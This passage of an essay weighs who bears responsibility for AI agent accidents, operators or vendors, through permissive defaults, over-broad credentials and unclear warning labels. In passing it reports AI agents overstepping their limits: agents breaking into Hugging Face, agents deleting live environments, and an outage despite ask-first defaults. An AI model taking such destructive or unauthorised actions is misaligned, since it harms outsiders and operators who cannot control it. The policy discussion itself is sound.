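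Courts may also have to decide how much care the makers of agents owe to outsiders. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A ruling might not settle how vendors and customers should share responsibility, because OpenAI both made and ran the agents.

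### User error or unsafe defaults

The case for holding operators responsible is strongest when the danger depends on their own circumstances. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is routine on a test system but disastrous on a live one, and the maker of a coding agent usually can't tell which kind of system the agent is working on. The operator can, and also decides whether to give the agent a credential that works on the live system.

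But operators don't always know what access they are granting, as PocketOS discovered with its token. The service that issues a credential is in the best position to explain what that credential allows.

Defaults raise a similar problem, because many people never change them. IMDA describes OpenClaw's settings as "permissive by default" and advises companies to tighten them. An author who can blame the operator for every accident has less reason to tighten the defaults for everyone. The usual objection to strict defaults is that they make an agent less useful and that people soon turn them off. The objection has some merit, since Kiro's default of asking first did not prevent the December outage. But an operator who loosens a strict setting has at least chosen to do so, while one who keeps a loose default may not know there was a choice.

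Warnings are an easier remedy, and vendors often point to them after an accident. They help only if a reader can tell what might go wrong, which was hard to do from the name of Claude's "Package managers only" setting. A label can at least state which destinations an agent can still reach, even if it can't describe every attack.

Unequal expertise is the hardest objection to answer. AWS employs specialists in access control and sells tools for it, and one of its engineers still had a role that was too broad. Someone who installs a personal assistant at home is much less likely to get every setting right. They don't need technical skill to refuse to connect an agent to their bank or main email account, but they do need to know about the danger, and the author who markets the agent to them is in the best position to tell them. An author who sells to the general public therefore has less excuse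 for leaving the sandbox off than one who sells only to companies with security teams.
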